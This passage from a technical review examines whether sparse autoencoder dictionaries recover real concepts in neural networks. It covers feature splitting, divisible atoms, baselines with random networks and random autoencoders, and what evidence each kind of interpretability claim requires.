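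But the matching criterion is loose. An equal mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it counts as a match for either. Each larger dictionary is also compared with the small one separately. Two atoms that both match a third can be about 91 degrees apart, so a "persistent" atom need not match the same direction in every dictionary. Matching atoms by activity instead of direction gives some reassurance, since 60 per cent of the Gemini atoms and 66 per cent of the Nemotron atoms persisted by that measure.

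Atoms can also recur without any concepts. If eight atoms are evenly spaced around a disc, every larger, evenly spaced dictionary has an atom close to each of them, and all eight recur. In thousands of dimensions, random atoms would almost never come so close, so the 70 per cent figure is strong evidence of common structure. But an individual atom could still represent either a concept or one patch of a curved surface with few dimensions.

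The evidence about parents depends on sparsity as well as size. The number of active atoms rose from 32 in the smallest dictionaries to 128 in the largest. For the prefix "a", detection of the parent got worse as dictionaries grew and then recovered, as the theory predicts. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries 128 active atoms too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a sparsity limit may be the main cause of feature splitting, which agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments.

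Both models in these tests are embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next. The largest dictionaries for the two models had about 11,000 atoms with closely correlated activity, or 8 per cent of their atoms. That overlap suggests some atoms reflect properties of text that different networks detect.

### Larger dictionaries and divisible atoms

Leask and colleagues argue that no dictionary size gives a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. They test whether the set is complete and whether its parts can be divided.

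Stitching tests whether a smaller dictionary is complete by adding atoms to it from a larger one. If adding an atom lowers the reconstruction error, the atom supplies information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If adding it raises the error, it probably duplicates atoms already there, so it replaces them instead. In GPT-2 small, atoms with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. Of the 1,536 atoms in one dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of those 657 responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smaller dictionary reconstructed text with that phrase unusually badly.

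To test whether the atoms could be broken down further, they trained a second autoencoder on them, treating each of 49,152 atoms as a data point. This meta-dictionary had 2,304 entries and used about four for each atom. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into entries for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A language model that was given descriptions of an atom's entries picked the atom's own description from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The entries also resembled the atoms of an ordinary dictionary of similar size.

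Peng and colleagues' theory predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, so it can account for the missing atoms. The divisible atoms are a more serious challenge. Peng and colleagues reply that these are "molecules", mixtures that form when a dictionary has too few atoms or too strict a sparsity limit. With 2,048 atoms, their atom for the prefix "a" was active on only 24 per cent of inputs that began with "ab", while another atom combined "ab" with "a". With 131,072 atoms, the "a" atom was active on 95 per cent of those inputs. Leask and colleagues' GPT-2 dictionaries averaged only 35 to 44 active atoms at every size, so too strict a sparsity limit could explain their divisible atoms.

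This reply is plausible, but Peng and colleagues measured the mixtures in smaller dictionaries against the atoms of their largest one. This comparison can't show that the largest dictionary's own atoms are indivisible. Training a meta-dictionary on those atoms would test this more directly.

The meta-dictionary is also weaker evidence than the Einstein example suggests. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in the atoms' directions, so the unexplained part of a typical atom was about two-thirds as long as the atom's deviation from the average. In the Einstein atom, that part could be specific to Einstein. A network could have a separate concept for Einstein and still place its direction near those for science and Germany. Leask and colleagues say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries.

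### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Readability alone is not good evidence that an atom is a learned concept, because a network that has learned nothing can also produce readable atoms. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. A language model then described each atom from examples and was scored on how well it could use the description to recognise where the atom was active. In many settings, the scores were similar for random and trained networks. They fell to about chance in a control that kept the trained weights but gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector.

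One explanation is that the text itself is sparse. If the word vectors are sparse mixtures of concepts, z = Gc, then multiplying them by a random matrix R gives (RG)c, another sparse mixture of the same concepts. An autoencoder could then recover c correctly from a random network. The concepts would be true of the text even though the network had not learned them.

Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders miss what trained networks learn. In trained models, atoms in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while atoms in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. Other tests distinguish trained networks from random ones better. Bricken and colleagues found that a random one-layer model scored clearly lower than a trained one, and autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a model trained on chess than from a random one. The controls therefore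 undermine the inference that readable atoms are learned concepts, but they do not settle whether the atoms of trained networks are correct.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept each atom at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. On Gemma 2 2B, these baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for full training, and 0.73 on a test of targeted edits, compared with 0.72. Standard scores are thus poor evidence that training found particular directions. However, the baseline with limited movement still leaves plenty of room for learning, because an atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that starting direction.

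### Which claims need a unique dictionary

Many uses of sparse autoencoders don't depend on the four-step argument. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish recovering a specified set of concepts from describing atoms, explaining a network's computation and performing a task. The claims below are in order of the evidence they require, from least to most demanding.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Unique dictionary needed? |
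|---|---|---|
| This atom suggests a pattern worth investigating | An independent test of the pattern | No |
| This atom's strength predicts a property of the text | Accuracy on new text, compared with a classifier on the raw activations | No |
| Changing activations along this direction has this effect | An intervention with suitable controls | No |
| This atom is a concept the network uses | Identifiability of the direction, evidence that training found it, and evidence that the unedited network relies on it | Yes, at least for this atom |

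Search and hypothesis generation only require some atoms to point to something interesting. An atom that mixes two concepts can still lead a researcher to a real pattern in a collection of documents, which the researcher can then check without the dictionary. Prediction is similar, though a dictionary may not be the best tool for it. A dictionary is not always the best tool for control either. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a comparison of methods for changing the language in which a model answers. A direction computed directly from labelled activations scored 84.5, while the equivalent method with autoencoder features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

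A causal claim needs an intervention because a geometric match can mislead. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained autoencoders on a small artificial network with 22 well-represented features. In a poorly trained autoencoder, every feature had an atom with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but for 17 of the 22, that atom was never active when the feature was present. In a well-trained autoencoder, the same failure occurred for 2 of the 22. Some of these failures occurred because two features pointed in opposite directions, and absolute similarity ignores sign, so the atom for one also counted as a match for the other. Steering along an atom that failed to detect a feature could still change that feature.

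The measured effect of an edit also depends on how the researcher makes it. Replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction removes everything the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change, D(a′ − a), to the original activation, where a is the original code and a′ the edited one. This keeps the reconstruction error in place, so the measured effect comes from the edit alone.

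Even a clean edit along a direction doesn't show that the network normally uses that direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a direction with two components, one that correlated with a concept but didn't affect the output, and one that affected the output but was normally inactive. Editing along the combined direction passed the signal from the first component to the second and changed the answer by a route the network didn't otherwise use. The opposite error is also possible, because removing a feature that the network does use may change nothing if the network has another route to the same answer.

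Interventions also can't replace identifiability, because editing along a "cat" direction and editing along a "cat plus car" direction can both change what a model writes. To choose between the two directions, a researcher needs inputs in which cats and cars vary separately, and evidence that later layers respond to one direction itself and not just to its overlap with the other.
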